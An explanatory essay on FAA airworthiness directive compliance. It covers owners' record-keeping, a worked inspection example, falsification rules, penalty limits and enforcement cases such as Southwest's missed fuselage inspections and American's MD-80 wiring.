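The FAA fines a company for the role in which it broke the rules, whatever else the company does. Two cases from 2026 illustrate this, although both concern maintenance rather than directives. In February, the FAA (2026) proposed a penalty of $2,839,900 against PEMCO World Air Services, a repair station in Tampa, Florida. It alleged that PEMCO had knowingly used expired adhesives, paints, resins and other products on five Frontier Airlines aircraft, and had not followed the aircraft's maintenance manual or PEMCO's own quality control manual. The FAA did not accuse Frontier of anything in its announcement, although the airline was primarily responsible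 for its aircraft under section 121.363.

In August, the FAA (2026) proposed a $60,000 penalty against Lycoming over work unrelated to its piston pins. The FAA alleged that Lycoming worked on four of its engines in September 2024 and released them without replacing a required part of the exhaust system. Lycoming designs and makes these engines, but the FAA charged it as a repair station that had failed to follow "the manufacturer's manual", which was Lycoming's own. Both penalties were still proposals when the FAA announced them, and each company had 30 days to respond.

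### Buyers

A directive continues to apply when an aircraft changes hands. A buyer who flies an aircraft with an overdue directive violates section 39.7 on the first flight, even if the seller missed the deadline years earlier. The battery cable inspection on Borer's jet had been due since August 1996, more than four years before American took the jet on. American's staff had compared the records with the maintenance requirements and thought everything was up to date, but the company was still liable.

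The FAA did not charge American for the previous operator's flights. It also did not charge American for its own flights before March 2001, because complaints about violations more than two years old can be dismissed.

*Federal Aviation Administration v. High Exposure* (Kolko, 2001) also suggests that buyers do not answer for the seller's flights. Kolko, the judge whom the Administrator later overruled in the Ace case, fined High Exposure $2,000 for flying a Piper 134 hours past the deadlines for checking its fuel valve and muffler. The company said one of its repair shops had done the work, but could not prove it. The records also showed an earlier overrun of about 116 hours, discovered at an inspection in October 1997, but the FAA had not charged the company with it. Kolko guessed in a footnote that this was because the company said it had not owned or operated the aircraft until June 1997.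 His guess is weak evidence of the FAA's reasons, but it fits the wording of section 39.7.

In the Ace case, Kolko worried that buyers had no way of knowing about directives unless the seller provided them. The Administrator answered that the FAA publishes all directives on its website for free. A buyer can learn there which directives apply, but needs the maintenance records or an inspection of the aircraft to find out whether the previous owner did the work. None of American's witnesses had examined the jet's wiring, although doing so might have shown whether the yearly inspections were still necessary.

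## How does an operator prove that it has complied?

An operator proves compliance mainly through the aircraft's maintenance records, which it must show to the FAA or the NTSB on request. A mechanic makes a signed entry after doing the work. The owner or operator separately keeps a current record of the aircraft's status under each directive that applies to it.

### The status record

Section 91.417(a)(2)(v), in eCFR's *Maintenance records*, requires the registered owner or operator to keep a record of the current status of applicable directives. For each one, the record must give:

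- the method of compliance;
- the directive's number and revision date; and
- if the directive requires repeated action, the time and date when the next action is due.

The method matters because a directive may offer a choice, such as inspecting a part repeatedly or replacing it. A record that said only "complied" would not show whether more inspections were due.

The section does not prescribe a form. *Part 91 Maintenance and Inspection Records* (2024), a draft FAA circular that covers most private aircraft, lets owners choose any system that contains the required information. It includes a sample form with one line for each directive and warns that some commercial record-keeping software may not meet the rules.

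Older logbooks often have a single line after an annual inspection, such as "All AD complied through this date", where AD stands for airworthiness directive. When asked whether later owners and mechanics could rely on such a line, the FAA (2016) said they could not, because the owner must keep a record for each applicable directive. A buyer who inherits a blanket statement therefore still has to find out what was done about each one.

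The equivalent rule for airlines is section 121.380(a)(2)(vi). As quoted in an FAA legal interpretation, it requires an airline to record the current status of applicable directives, "including the date and methods of compliance", and when any recurring action is next due. The airline may keep the record in code if it can preserve and retrieve the information. Section 135.439(a)(2)(v), in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), has the same wording for charter operators with a continuous maintenance programme. Operators of smaller charter aircraft generally follow section 91.417. That section does not mention the date of compliance, but the mechanic's entry must include it.

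### A worked example

Suppose a directive for a light aeroplane, with the invented number 2026-99-01, takes effect on January 15, 2026. It requires a check of the wing attachment fittings for cracks within the next 100 hours of service, and at least every 1,000 hours of service after that.

One aeroplane has flown 4,210 hours when the directive takes effect, so its first inspection is due by 4,310 hours. The owner takes it to a mechanic on March 12, at 4,290 hours, and the mechanic finds no cracks.

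Section 43.9, in eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, Rebuilding, and Alteration*, sets out what the mechanic must write. The entry needs a description of the work, the date of completion, and the signature, certificate number and kind of certificate of the person approving it. If somebody else did the work, it must also have that person's name. In this case it could read:

> March 12, 2026. Inspected left and right wing attachment fittings for cracks as required by paragraph (g) of AD 2026-99-01. No cracks found. [Signature] J. Smith, mechanic (airframe), certificate no. 0000000.

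Nobody may approve the aeroplane for return to service until the mechanic has made this entry. Smith's signature approves only the work described, not compliance with any other directive.

The entry does not mention flight hours, because section 43.9 does not require them. The owner has to keep track of them, and without the figure of 4,290 nobody could work out the next deadline. Using the columns of the FAA's sample form, the owner's line for this directive would be:

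| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Directive number | 2026-99-01 |
| Revision date | January 15, 2026 (original issue) |
| Subject | Wing attachment fittings |
| Method of compliance | Inspection under paragraph (g), no cracks |
| Date of compliance | March 12, 2026 |
| Total time in service at compliance | 4,290 hours |
| Compliance due | 4,310 hours |
| One time or recurring | Recurring, every 1,000 hours |
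| Next compliance due | 5,290 hours |

The next deadline is 1,000 hours after the actual inspection, not 1,000 hours after the first deadline. If the aeroplane flies 50 hours a month, it will reach the new deadline, 5,290 hours, in November 2027. From then on, flying it without another inspection is unlawful unless the FAA has approved a later deadline or permitted a flight to a repair facility. An owner who takes off at 5,289 hours on a two-hour trip will violate section 39.7 after the first hour.

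Time in service runs from when the aircraft leaves the ground until it touches down, so taxiing does not count. Many owners of small aeroplanes read the hours from a meter that also runs on the ground. The FAA's draft allows this because the meter overstates the flying time, which makes owners inspect early.

Suppose the owner forgets, has the inspection done at 5,320 hours, and the mechanic again finds no cracks. The clean result does not show that the owner complied, and the flights between the deadline and the inspection were still unlawful. The AD ARC's summary sheet, *Part 39 Proposal* (2011), explains that a missed inspection makes an aircraft unairworthy because the inspection establishes that the aircraft is still safe.

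If a mechanic finds the missed deadline at the annual inspection, section 43.11 requires the mechanic to give the owner or lessee a signed and dated list of what is wrong. The owner must keep this list until somebody has fixed the defects and approved the aircraft for return to service.

### Keeping, selling and losing records

The owner must keep the mechanic's entry until the work is repeated or superseded, or for one year after the work. The owner must keep the status record for as long as they have the aircraft, and transfer it to the buyer if they sell the aircraft.

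For one-time work, such as a required modification, section 91.417 read literally lets the owner throw away the mechanic's signed entry after a year and keep only the line in the status record. That line does not need a mechanic's signature, so a careful owner would keep the signed entry too.

Under section 91.419, the seller of an aircraft must give the buyer the status record at the time of sale, along with any detailed work records the seller is still required to keep. The buyer may let the seller keep the work records, but the buyer remains responsible for making them available to the FAA.

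An owner who loses the records violates section 91.417, even if the aircraft meets every directive. The owner also has little evidence against a charge under section 39.7. High Exposure had this problem when it could not prove its claim that a shop had checked its Piper. FAA's *AC 43-9C* (1998), an advisory circular on maintenance records, says that missing or insufficient records may also invalidate the aircraft's airworthiness certificate.

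Under the FAA's 2024 draft, owners should first look for copies of missing records, for example at the repair stations that worked on the aircraft. If that fails, mechanics may have to inspect the aircraft in detail to find out which directives have been carried out. A mechanic can often see whether a part has been replaced or a wire rerouted, but a crack inspection leaves no trace on a sound fitting. The practical solution then is to repeat the inspection, which also starts a new 1,000-hour interval.

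Lost records of flight hours are harder to replace. The draft lets an owner who cannot find other records give a best estimate of the total time in a notarised statement. But in discussing equipment older than the record-keeping rules, it accepts only actual records of time in service for compliance with directives. An owner who does not know when a part reached a limit may therefore have to treat the limit as already passed.

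### False entries

Records are useful as proof only if people fill them in honestly. Until November 2025, the ban on false maintenance entries was in section 43.12. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance records* (2023) prohibited fraudulent or intentionally false entries in any record required to show compliance with part 43, the FAA's maintenance rules, and reproducing such records for a fraudulent purpose.

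FAA's *Falsification, Reproduction, Alteration, Omission, or Incorrect Statements* (2025) moved the ban from section 43.12, which is now empty, to section 3.403, and combined it with similar bans from across the agency's regulations. The new ban applies to parts 43, 91, 121 and 135, which contain the requirements for directive records, but not to part 39 itself.

According to the FAA's 2024 proposal, as quoted by the law firm Rupprecht Law, a statement is intentionally false if it is false, it concerns a material fact, and the person making it knows that it is false. That knowledge distinguishes a false entry from a mistaken one. Fraud also requires an intent to deceive and that someone act in reliance on the statement. If Smith signed for the fittings without looking at them, his entry would be intentionally false.

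But suppose the owner accidentally wrote 4,920 hours in the status record instead of 4,290. The next inspection would then appear to be due at 5,920 hours, which is 630 hours too late. The owner would not have falsified anything, but would still violate section 39.7 on every flight past 5,290 hours. The American Air Network case suggests that these flights would be unlawful even if the owner honestly believed the inspection was not yet due.

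The new rule also prohibits knowingly omitting a material fact. According to *Falsification rulemaking*, an article by a lawyer at the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), few of the old rules did so. An owner who knows that an inspection is overdue and leaves it out of the status record now risks the same penalties as one who invents an inspection. The FAA can impose a civil penalty or revoke any certificate the person holds, even one unrelated to the record. ARSA first read the rule as leaving the substance unchanged for maintenance personnel. That seems right for false entries but understates the change for omissions, which section 43.12 did not mention.

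The FAA had proposed to prohibit unintentional errors too. Industry groups objected that this would punish honest mistakes and discourage people from reporting safety problems. The FAA narrowed the proposal, so for an innocent error it can act only against the certificate or approval to which the error was material.

Falsifying records can also be a crime. Under section 1001 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement in a matter within federal jurisdiction can go to prison for up to five years. Section 38 of the same title covers fraud involving aircraft parts, including false records about them. The maximum sentence is 15 years if the fraud concerned the part's aviation quality and the part was installed in an aircraft, and higher if the part's failure seriously injures or kills someone.

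### Alternative methods and special flight permits

An operator that cannot or does not want to follow a directive exactly needs an approved alternative method of compliance. An FAA order of 2007, which the AD ARC reprinted, answers operators' questions about when they need one:

| What the operator wants to do | Does it need approval? |
|---|---|
| Copy the directive's steps onto its own work cards | No, if the cards match the directive precisely |
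| Use a different fastener from the one specified | Yes, unless the directive permits substitutes |
| Follow a later revision of the service bulletin | Yes, unless the manufacturer has already obtained approval for it |
| Repair a crack by a method the manufacturer approved but the directive does not allow | Yes |
| Rely on work done before the directive came out | Perhaps, depending on whether the directive gives credit for it |

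The requirement extends to documents that the bulletin cites. If a directive requires the steps in a bulletin, and the bulletin refers to a manual that in turn refers to a manual of standard practices, an operator needs approval to use a different standard practice.

The order also gives the example of an altered aircraft. A directive requires a visual inspection for cracks, but a previous owner has riveted a doubler, or reinforcing plate, over the area. The plate may have strengthened the structure enough to make the inspection unnecessary, or it may be hiding a crack. Under section 39.17, the operator must either propose another way to inspect the area or show that the repair has removed the danger.

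Manufacturers can apply for alternatives too, and often obtain "global" ones that any operator may use. The FAA office named in the directive can tell operators what it has already approved. An approval may outlast the directive it was for. When the FAA proposed its Ercoupe directive in 2011, it said it would still accept alternatives approved under an earlier directive, 52-02-02. Operators would have to notify their FAA inspector or local office before using any alternative.

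A special flight permit only allows the aircraft to fly to a repair facility and does not count as compliance. Under section 39.23, some operators, typically airlines, have standing authority for such flights in their FAA-approved operating terms. Everyone else applies to the local FAA office, explaining the purpose and route of the flight and how the aircraft falls short of airworthiness requirements. The FAA can set conditions, or refuse the permit if the aircraft cannot make the trip safely, and a directive can prohibit these flights.

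In the worked example, an owner stranded at 5,290 hours could ask for a permit to fly to Smith's workshop. It is harder to say whether the FAA should agree, because nobody knows whether the fittings have cracked.

### The dispute over exact compliance

Airlines have complained that the FAA treats trivial departures from service bulletins as violations. In the AD ARC's working group, industry members expressed "frustration and dismay" at how closely inspectors examined bulletin instructions that had no effect on the unsafe condition. Some of those instructions contained typographical errors, and others gave the wrong way to reach the inspection area.

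AD ARC's summary reports an unattributed reply in the working group that some departures from bulletins had left the unsafe condition uncorrected. The FAA's staff made the same argument in an appendix and cited the American Airlines wiring case.

Some industry members also argued that, because section 39.11 refers to actions "to resolve an unsafe condition", a directive could not require steps that did nothing to resolve it, such as the procedure for opening and closing a panel. The FAA rejected this argument in its 2011 proposed interpretation because section 39.11 describes what directives contain but does not limit the agency's power under the statute. The FAA may require any step reasonably related to fixing the problem, including steps to get access to it.

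A similar argument concerned a 2007 directive on the chemical oxygen generators above passengers' seats, which required "all the applicable actions" in a bulletin. One suggestion was that "applicable" meant whatever actions the operator judged necessary for safety. The FAA answered that the word meant the actions the bulletin prescribes for a particular aeroplane, given its configuration and what the mechanics find. For example, a bulletin may require one repair for a small crack and another for a large one.

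The FAA staff's practical objection to an exception for minor departures was that inspectors would disagree about what was minor. Enforcement cases would then depend on whether the operator had believed in good faith that its departure did not matter, instead of on whether it had followed the directive. The staff added that truly minor departures were easy to approve and the FAA handled requests for alternatives around the clock, so a slight error in spacing cable ties, for instance, should not ground an aircraft.

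This is a good argument against letting operators judge for themselves, but it does not fully address the complaint about faulty bulletins. An operator cannot sensibly follow an erroneous instruction, and it should not have to prove that its correction is safe when the mistake is obvious. The staff also accepted that an aircraft might be grounded if the FAA lacked the data to assess a departure such as an untested substitute for a critical part.

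The working group proposed a short form on which anyone could report an error in a bulletin and ask whether correcting it required an alternative. It also wanted manufacturers to separate the critical steps in a bulletin from those where operators could use their normal methods. FAA staff supported this because operators would then need approval only to depart from the critical steps. Many bulletins now label the critical steps "required for compliance", and directives based on them typically let operators use other accepted methods for the rest.

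## How does the FAA find violations and punish them, and does it work?

The FAA learns of missed directives from its inspectors, maintenance records, whistleblowers and the airlines themselves. It may only require the operator to correct the problem, or it may impose a fine or take away the operator's certificate. The fines can be very large because each flight by an aircraft that hasn't complied with a directive is a separate violation, but in the two best-known directive cases the FAA asked for a small fraction of the maximum. Much of the evidence on how well enforcement works dates from 2008, when the FAA's handling of Southwest Airlines became a scandal.

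### How violations come to light

Airlines do far more maintenance than the FAA could watch. The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation (DOT), the FAA's parent department, audits the FAA and has testified to the Senate that the FAA "would never have enough inspectors" to monitor everything continuously. Inspectors therefore examine a sample of aircraft and records. They are also supposed to review the system each airline uses to track its directives. A fault in that system can affect a whole fleet, and an inspector who looks at one aircraft may not see it.

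In the 1990s the FAA introduced the Air Transportation Oversight System, which was meant to send inspectors where the risk was highest. But inspectors often missed planned inspections. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA’s Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) cites a 2005 finding that they had missed 26 percent of planned inspections, more than half of them in areas the FAA had already identified as risky. At Southwest, inspectors had not reviewed the airline's system for complying with directives since 1999. By March 2007, they had left 21 key inspections undone for at least five years.

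Records are easier to check than aircraft, and missing entries can reveal a violation, as they did with the battery cables on Jeffrey Borer's jet. But inspectors can't tell from a record that a mechanic did the work badly. FAA inspectors found American Airlines' wiring faults by examining the wiring on the aircraft.

Airlines can also report themselves under the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline that discovers a violation tells the FAA, stops it and proposes a "comprehensive fix", the FAA's term for a change that deals with the cause. If the FAA accepts the disclosure, the airline pays no penalty. Nextgov's *FAA moves to improve safety oversight* (2008) reports that the FAA had depended on airlines to report their problems this way.

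Whistleblowers matter most when these other methods fail. In the Southwest case, the whistleblowers were two FAA inspectors, who complained about a colleague as well as the airline.

### From a correction to a fine

The FAA can close a minor case once the operator has corrected the problem, or it can take administrative action, such as a warning notice, which carries no fine. For a more serious violation, it can seek a civil penalty by sending the operator a notice that proposes an amount and usually allows 30 days for a reply. The two sides may then hold an informal conference and negotiate. The statute lets the government settle for less than it first asked, and according to AIN's *FAA ‘Willing to Accept’ $10.2 Million from Southwest* (2008), most FAA penalties end up below the proposed amount.

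The FAA can also suspend or revoke a certificate. A pilot may lose several months of flying, as Glen Hardwick did. An airline cannot operate without its certificate, so either penalty is much heavier for it than a fine.

Section 46301 of title 49 of the U.S. Code sets the maximum civil penalty. The FAA Reauthorization Act of May 2024 raised it to $75,000 a violation for companies that are not small businesses. In the U.S. Code (2022) the figure was $25,000, which inflation adjustments had brought to $41,577 by 2024. The Department of Transportation's *Revisions to Civil Penalty Amounts, 2025* (2024) gives these limits for violations from December 30, 2024:

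| Who violated the rule | Maximum for each violation |
|---|---|
| A company that is not a small business | $75,000 |
| An individual or small business, under most aviation safety rules | $17,062 |
| A pilot, mechanic or other airman acting as one | $1,875 |

A private owner who misses a directive would normally face the $17,062 limit. An owner who also flies the aircraft could fit the last row too, so the limit may depend on whether the FAA charges that person as an owner or as a pilot.

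These amounts usually rise with inflation every January, but they did not in 2026. Stars Hazmat's *PHMSA Civil Penalty Amounts Will Not Increase for 2026* (2026), an article about one of the FAA's sister agencies, explains that the law requires agencies to use the previous October's consumer price index, and that a government shutdown prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing it. In February 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inflation adjustments of civil monetary penalties* still listed the FAA amounts that took effect in December 2024.

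Because the limit applies to each flight, 50 unlawful flights could cost an airline up to $3.75 million.

### Who decides a contested penalty

If a company contests a penalty of up to $1.2 million, the FAA can decide the case itself. An administrative law judge holds a hearing, either side may appeal to the Administrator, and the company can then ask a federal appeals court to review the decision. Above $1.2 million, only a federal district court can hear the case. For individuals the limit is $100,000. For violations before the 2024 act, the limits are $400,000 for larger companies and $50,000 for individuals and small businesses.

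Congress seems to have overlooked small businesses when it set the new penalty limits. The $1.2 million limit excludes them and the $100,000 limit applies only to individuals, so neither covers a small business's violation after May 2024.

Pilots, flight engineers, mechanics and repairmen can appeal a fine to the NTSB instead of the FAA Administrator, and they do not have to pay while the appeal is pending. However, the NTSB can replace the fine with a suspension or revocation of their certificate.

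In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not use its own judges to fine people for securities fraud. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuit that common-law courts traditionally heard, and fraud was one of them. The ruling cast doubt on fines that other agencies impose through their own judges. AOPA wrote afterwards that at least some FAA fines would probably need a jury, although suspensions of pilots' certificates probably would not.

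No appeals court decision described in the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) has taken this power away from the FAA, and one has upheld it. Axalta, a paint supplier, gave FedEx a can of flammable paint to send by air, and the paint spilled when the lid came loose. The FAA fined Axalta $1,900 for poor packaging. Axalta cited *Jarkesy*, but the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected its argument and upheld the fine.

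The Third Circuit relied on an exception for "public rights". In an older case, *Atlas Roofing*, the Supreme Court had allowed in-house fines for breaches of workplace safety rules. It explained in *Jarkesy* that those rules resembled "a detailed building code" and did not come from the common law, and the Third Circuit thought the same of the packaging rules. Airworthiness directives are at least as technical. A rule that an engine needs a new piston pin within 25 hours of service looks much more like a building code than like the law of fraud, so the same reasoning would probably allow in-house fines for missed directives.

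Other courts may disagree. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, asks whether the executive and legislature alone could historically decide that kind of case. It has ruled that the health department could not use its own judges to fine a shop for selling unauthorised vapes, partly because the common law had long allowed lawsuits over bad food and wine. An airline such as Southwest or American, both based in Texas, could try a similar argument, since passengers have long been able to sue careless carriers.

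In 2026 the Supreme Court also ruled on fines proposed by the federal communications regulator. It held in *FCC v. AT&T* that an agency may order a company to pay if the order is not binding and the government must prove its case to a jury before it collects. The ruling is unlikely to help the FAA, because the FAA's orders are binding. Under section 46301, a court that collects an in-house FAA penalty may not reconsider whether the company was liable or how much it owes.

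The Supreme Court may soon clarify the exception in a case about Labor Department penalties against a farm, which the government lost in the Third Circuit. SCOTUSblog's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC* lists the argument for November 10, 2026. The decision should not threaten the largest FAA penalties, because those already have to go to a district court if the two sides cannot settle.

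### Southwest and the fuselage cracks

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. Airworthiness directive 2004-18-06, from September 2004, addressed fuselage cracks in older 737s. It required airlines to inspect an aircraft's fuselage every 4,500 flights once the aircraft had made 35,000 flights.

Southwest missed some of these inspections on 46 aircraft. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the airline said it discovered this on March 14, 2007 and told the FAA's principal maintenance inspector the next day. FAA rules required Southwest to ground the aircraft and the inspector to make sure it did. Instead of telling Southwest to ground them, he encouraged it to file a voluntary disclosure, which would spare it a penalty. The FAA accepted the disclosure on March 19.

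Southwest said at that point that it was in compliance, meaning that it had inspected or grounded every affected aircraft, but it kept flying aircraft it had not inspected. In the eight days after it first notified the FAA, the 46 aircraft made 1,451 flights with about 145,000 passengers. Several of them stopped more than once at airports where mechanics could have done the inspections. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

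Two FAA inspectors and Southwest officials reported that the principal inspector had knowingly allowed these flights. He was also dealing with a former subordinate, Southwest's regulatory compliance manager, who had joined the airline within two weeks of leaving the FAA. The manager ran both Southwest's directive programme and its voluntary disclosures.

The FAA's own reviews had established the principal inspector's role by April 2007, but the agency did not begin enforcement against Southwest until November. In the meantime, someone filed an anonymous complaint against one of the whistleblowers. The FAA took him off his oversight duties for five months while it investigated the complaint, which nobody ever substantiated. It transferred the principal inspector to another office but never fully relieved him of oversight duties.

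In February 2008 the chairman of the House transportation committee asked the inspector general to investigate. On March 6 the FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty. According to Defense Daily, the FAA alleged that the 46 aircraft had made 59,791 flights without the required inspections between June 18, 2006 and March 14, 2007, and another 1,451 after Southwest knew about the problem. The inspector general estimated that the aircraft had carried 6 million passengers in total.

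Southwest at first defended itself, calling the inspections "routine and redundant" and saying the lapse was "never a safety of flight issue", according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Hits Southwest Airlines with Record $10.2 Million Proposed Fine* (2008). Its chief executive, Gary Kelly, said in a company statement that the airline had completed over 99 percent of the inspections, reported the gap voluntarily and reinspected the aircraft within ten days. Within days he had seen the first results of an internal investigation, and he said in another company statement that some of them concerned him.

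The airline's strongest point was that it had reported itself, which is a reason to forgive the flights it made before it knew, but not the 1,451 it made afterward. The claim about safety is hard to accept, because the directive was meant to find cracks before they spread, and five of the aircraft had cracks.

Southwest settled with the FAA in 2009 and agreed to pay $7.5 million. It was to pay in three instalments of $2.5 million, the last due in January 2011, according to NBC DFW's *Southwest Fined for Flying Without Inspections*. The FAA said in an announcement reprinted by AviationPros that the penalty would double to $15 million if Southwest did not make certain safety improvements. The 13 improvements covered its staff, manuals, organisation and training. An FAA spokeswoman told FlightGlobal that the settlement made Southwest "do much more than the minimum requirements".

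### American and the MD-80 wiring

Directive 2006-15-15 gave airlines until March 5, 2008 to inspect a bundle of hydraulic pump wires in the wheel wells of their MD-80 jets. If the wires rubbed against something and short-circuited, they could start a fire in the wheel well or ignite vapour in a nearby fuel tank. Airlines had to correct any damage they found by following the manufacturer's service bulletin.

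Occupational Health & Safety's *FAA Proposes Its Largest-Ever Civil Penalty Against American Airlines* gives the dates of American's failures. On March 25, 2008, FAA inspectors examined two of the airline's MD-80s, found that they did not comply and told its managers. American did more work on the fleet, but seven of the eight aircraft that the inspectors examined in Tulsa the next day still failed. On April 7 they examined nine more at Dallas/Fort Worth, and eight failed. A tenth, checked by American's own mechanics, also failed. The airline began grounding its MD-80s on April 8 to reinspect them and redo the work where necessary.

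The FAA later concluded that 286 aircraft had made 14,278 passenger flights without meeting the directive. In August 2010 it proposed a penalty of $24.2 million, the largest it had ever sought. American had completed the work by then and later settled with the FAA.

American had worked on the wires but had not followed the directive's instructions exactly, whereas Southwest had apparently forgotten its directive. American's case therefore became the main example in the industry's dispute with the FAA over exact compliance. But the airline had a clear warning on March 25, and two weeks later most of the aircraft the FAA examined still failed. A misunderstanding about one instruction would explain the first failures better than the later ones.

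The grounding also shows how section 39.7 works without a fine. American had to stop flying the aircraft in April 2008, more than two years before the FAA proposed any penalty.

### How far the fines fall below the maximum

The FAA alleged that Southwest made 61,242 flights in violation. The statute then allowed a penalty of up to $25,000 a flight, or about $1.53 billion for all of them. The FAA proposed $10.2 million, or $167 a flight, and settled for $7.5 million, which was $122 a flight, or about $1.25 a passenger. The maximum for only the 1,451 flights made after Southwest discovered its mistake was $36.3 million, more than three times what the FAA proposed.

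The FAA asked American for $1,695 a flight, ten times what it had asked of Southwest but still under 7 percent of the maximum. The maximum was probably never realistic in either case. A billion-dollar fine would threaten an airline's survival, and a court might well refuse to impose one for flights that ended safely.

Fines can also be low per flight for violations that don't involve directives. In January 2020 the FAA (2020) proposed to fine Southwest $3.92 million for 21,505 flights with incorrect weight and balance data, or $182 a flight.

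Two recently proposed penalties are much higher. In December 2025 the FAA proposed a penalty of $15,744,352.50 against Aery Aviation, which tows targets and banners for the US Navy with Learjets. The FAA alleges that Aery made 431 flights between July 2021 and April 2022 without the required maintenance or documentation. According to AIN, the FAA also says the towing equipment put the jets in a restricted category, so Aery needed FAA permission to fly them over crowded areas or near passenger airports. AIN's account does not mention a missed directive.

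Aery disputes almost all of this. It says the Navy had designated most of the flights as public aircraft operations, which the FAA does not regulate in the same way, and that the jets did not carry the equipment in question on the remaining flights. It also says the FAA counted flights by nine aircraft before Aery owned them. The company's president, Scott Beale, refers to about 550 flights rather than the FAA's 431. The case was still open when AIN asked the FAA about it, and the agency declined to comment.

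The FAA's proposed penalty against Aery works out to $36,530 a flight, which is 88 percent of the $41,577 limit per violation that applied just before the 2024 rise. The limit was lower when the flights took place. The FAA may be counting more than one violation on each flight, in which case the maximum per flight is higher. Beale calls Aery a small business. If it legally counts as one, its limit per violation is far below $36,530, and the FAA would need to count several violations a flight to reach the proposed amount.

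In the other, smaller case, the FAA (2026) proposed on July 22, 2026, to fine Southern Airways Express $263,750 for allegedly making 29 commercial flights in April 2025 in a Cessna Caravan with a faulty autopilot. The FAA says these flights broke the company's operations specifications, the approved terms under which it flies. In its announcement, the FAA does not allege that the company missed a directive either.

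| Case | Amount | Flights alleged | Amount per flight | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest, fuselage inspections, proposed | $10.2 million | 61,242 | $167 | 0.7% |
| Southwest, fuselage inspections, settled | $7.5 million | 61,242 | $122 | 0.5% |
| American, MD-80 wiring, proposed | $24.2 million | 14,278 | $1,695 | 6.8% |
| Southwest, weight data, proposed | $3.92 million | 21,505 | $182 | Under 1% |
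| Aery, proposed | $15.7 million | 431 | $36,530 | 88% or more |
| Southern, proposed | $263,750 | 29 | $9,095 | 12% |

The last column assumes one violation a flight. It uses $25,000 for the Southwest and American cases, $41,577 for Aery and $75,000 for Southern.

The FAA asked for much less per flight in the Southwest and American cases, which each involved more than 14,000 flights, than in the Aery and Southern cases, which each involved fewer than 500. The comparison is rough because the violations differ and the FAA has proved neither of the recent ones. But it suggests that the FAA considers whether the total is reasonable rather than multiplying a standard fine by the number of flights. An airline that misses a directive across a large fleet may pay much less per unlawful flight than a small company with one bad aircraft.

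The final amount may be lower still. In 2014 the FAA proposed a $12 million fine against Southwest over a contractor's repairs to 44 Boeing 737s (PBS, *FAA proposes to fine Southwest Airlines $12 million*, 2014). The government took a case about the airline's 737 maintenance to court and settled it for $2.8 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Southwest Airlines Agrees to Pay $2.8 Million to Settle Action*. Southwest faced up to $5.5 million more if it broke its promises, and had to supervise its contractors more closely.

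Beale complains that the FAA announces large penalties and then quietly settles for "pennies on the dollar", after the damage is done. Aery claims it lost contracts because of the announcement, which Beale first heard about from an AIN reporter, 38 months after the FAA had last contacted the company. If he is right, publicity punishes a company before anyone has decided whether it broke the law. For a large airline, the effect may be useful, since bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent than $122 a flight.

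### Do airlines comply?

After the Southwest scandal, the FAA audited US airlines' compliance with its directives. The Center for Public Integrity's *Broken Government* reports that the FAA announced a compliance rate of 98 percent in September 2008. Robert Sturgell, then the acting Administrator, said "in almost every instance the airlines are complying with our safety directives".

This is good evidence that airlines were not ignoring directives in general, but weaker evidence that the remaining failures were harmless. Southwest said it had done over 99 percent of its fuselage inspections, and it still flew five cracked aircraft. The FAA was also judging a system it ran itself, just after a scandal had given every airline a reason to check its records.

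The inspector general's June 2008 report found that Southwest had committed eight violations of four directives since December 2006, five of them in 2008, after the disclosure about fuselage cracks. The airline had promised fixes and the FAA had accepted them, but the violations continued. The inspector general warned that the FAA could not be sure the problem was unique to Southwest, because the agency's national programmes had the same weaknesses.

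He also found that an FAA inspector at Northwest Airlines had raised safety concerns, some of them valid, and that the FAA had told the inspector none had merit. After the airline complained about the inspector, his managers gave him office duties and restricted his work on the airline's premises.

The audit measured how well airlines complied with directives, and the inspector general's report examined how well the FAA found violations. An airline can comply with nearly all of its directives while the FAA does a poor job of finding the exceptions. The two sources suggest that compliance came mostly from the airlines' own maintenance systems and that the FAA did not reliably catch the failures of those systems. The figures are 18 years old, so they are weak evidence about compliance today.

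### Cooperation and leniency

The case for cooperative enforcement is that an airline knows more about its aircraft than the FAA can. Southwest found its own missed inspections when the FAA had not reviewed the airline's directive system for eight years. If Southwest had expected a very large fine for admitting the mistake, it might have inspected the aircraft without telling anyone. The FAA would then have had no chance to look for the cause or warn other airlines.

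The criticism that the programme let Southwest keep flying is only partly fair. The programme allowed the FAA to forgive a violation that had stopped, but it did not permit the airline to keep flying non-compliant aircraft. The principal inspector ignored the rule that such aircraft must stay on the ground.

But the programme made his decision easy to hide. He could accept and close a disclosure without anyone else's approval, and his office manager did not realise how serious this one was. The FAA was also supposed to accept a disclosure only if the airline had a comprehensive solution, yet it kept accepting new disclosures from Southwest about directives. The inspector general's criticism on this point applies to the programme, not just to one official. If an airline can repeatedly report the same kind of failure without paying a penalty or fixing the cause, it has little reason to spend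 money on a better system.

He also blamed the agency's culture. The FAA's 2003 "Customer Service Initiative" had defined its customers as the people and companies that asked it for certificates and other services, which in practice meant airlines and repair stations, not passengers.

A separate independent team spent 120 days on a review and made 13 recommendations on directives, voluntary disclosure, the FAA's culture and the work of its inspectors, as its members explained in AeroSafety World (2008). Neither this team nor the inspector general proposed ending the disclosure programme.

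The FAA accepted six of the inspector general's eight recommendations. From May 2008 an FAA manager had to approve each disclosure, and a senior official at the airline had to sign it. The FAA also agreed to check that airlines had fixed the cause of each violation they disclosed, to alert its managers to overdue inspections, and to bar former inspectors for two years from representing an airline they had inspected.

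The inspector general wanted the FAA to rotate its supervisory inspectors between airlines so that they would not grow too close to the companies they oversaw. The FAA refused, saying that regular moves would be hard on families and would cost $12 million a year for principal inspectors alone. The inspector general acknowledged the difficulty and suggested that the FAA could instead look for offices that had become too friendly with an airline and reassign the inspectors involved.

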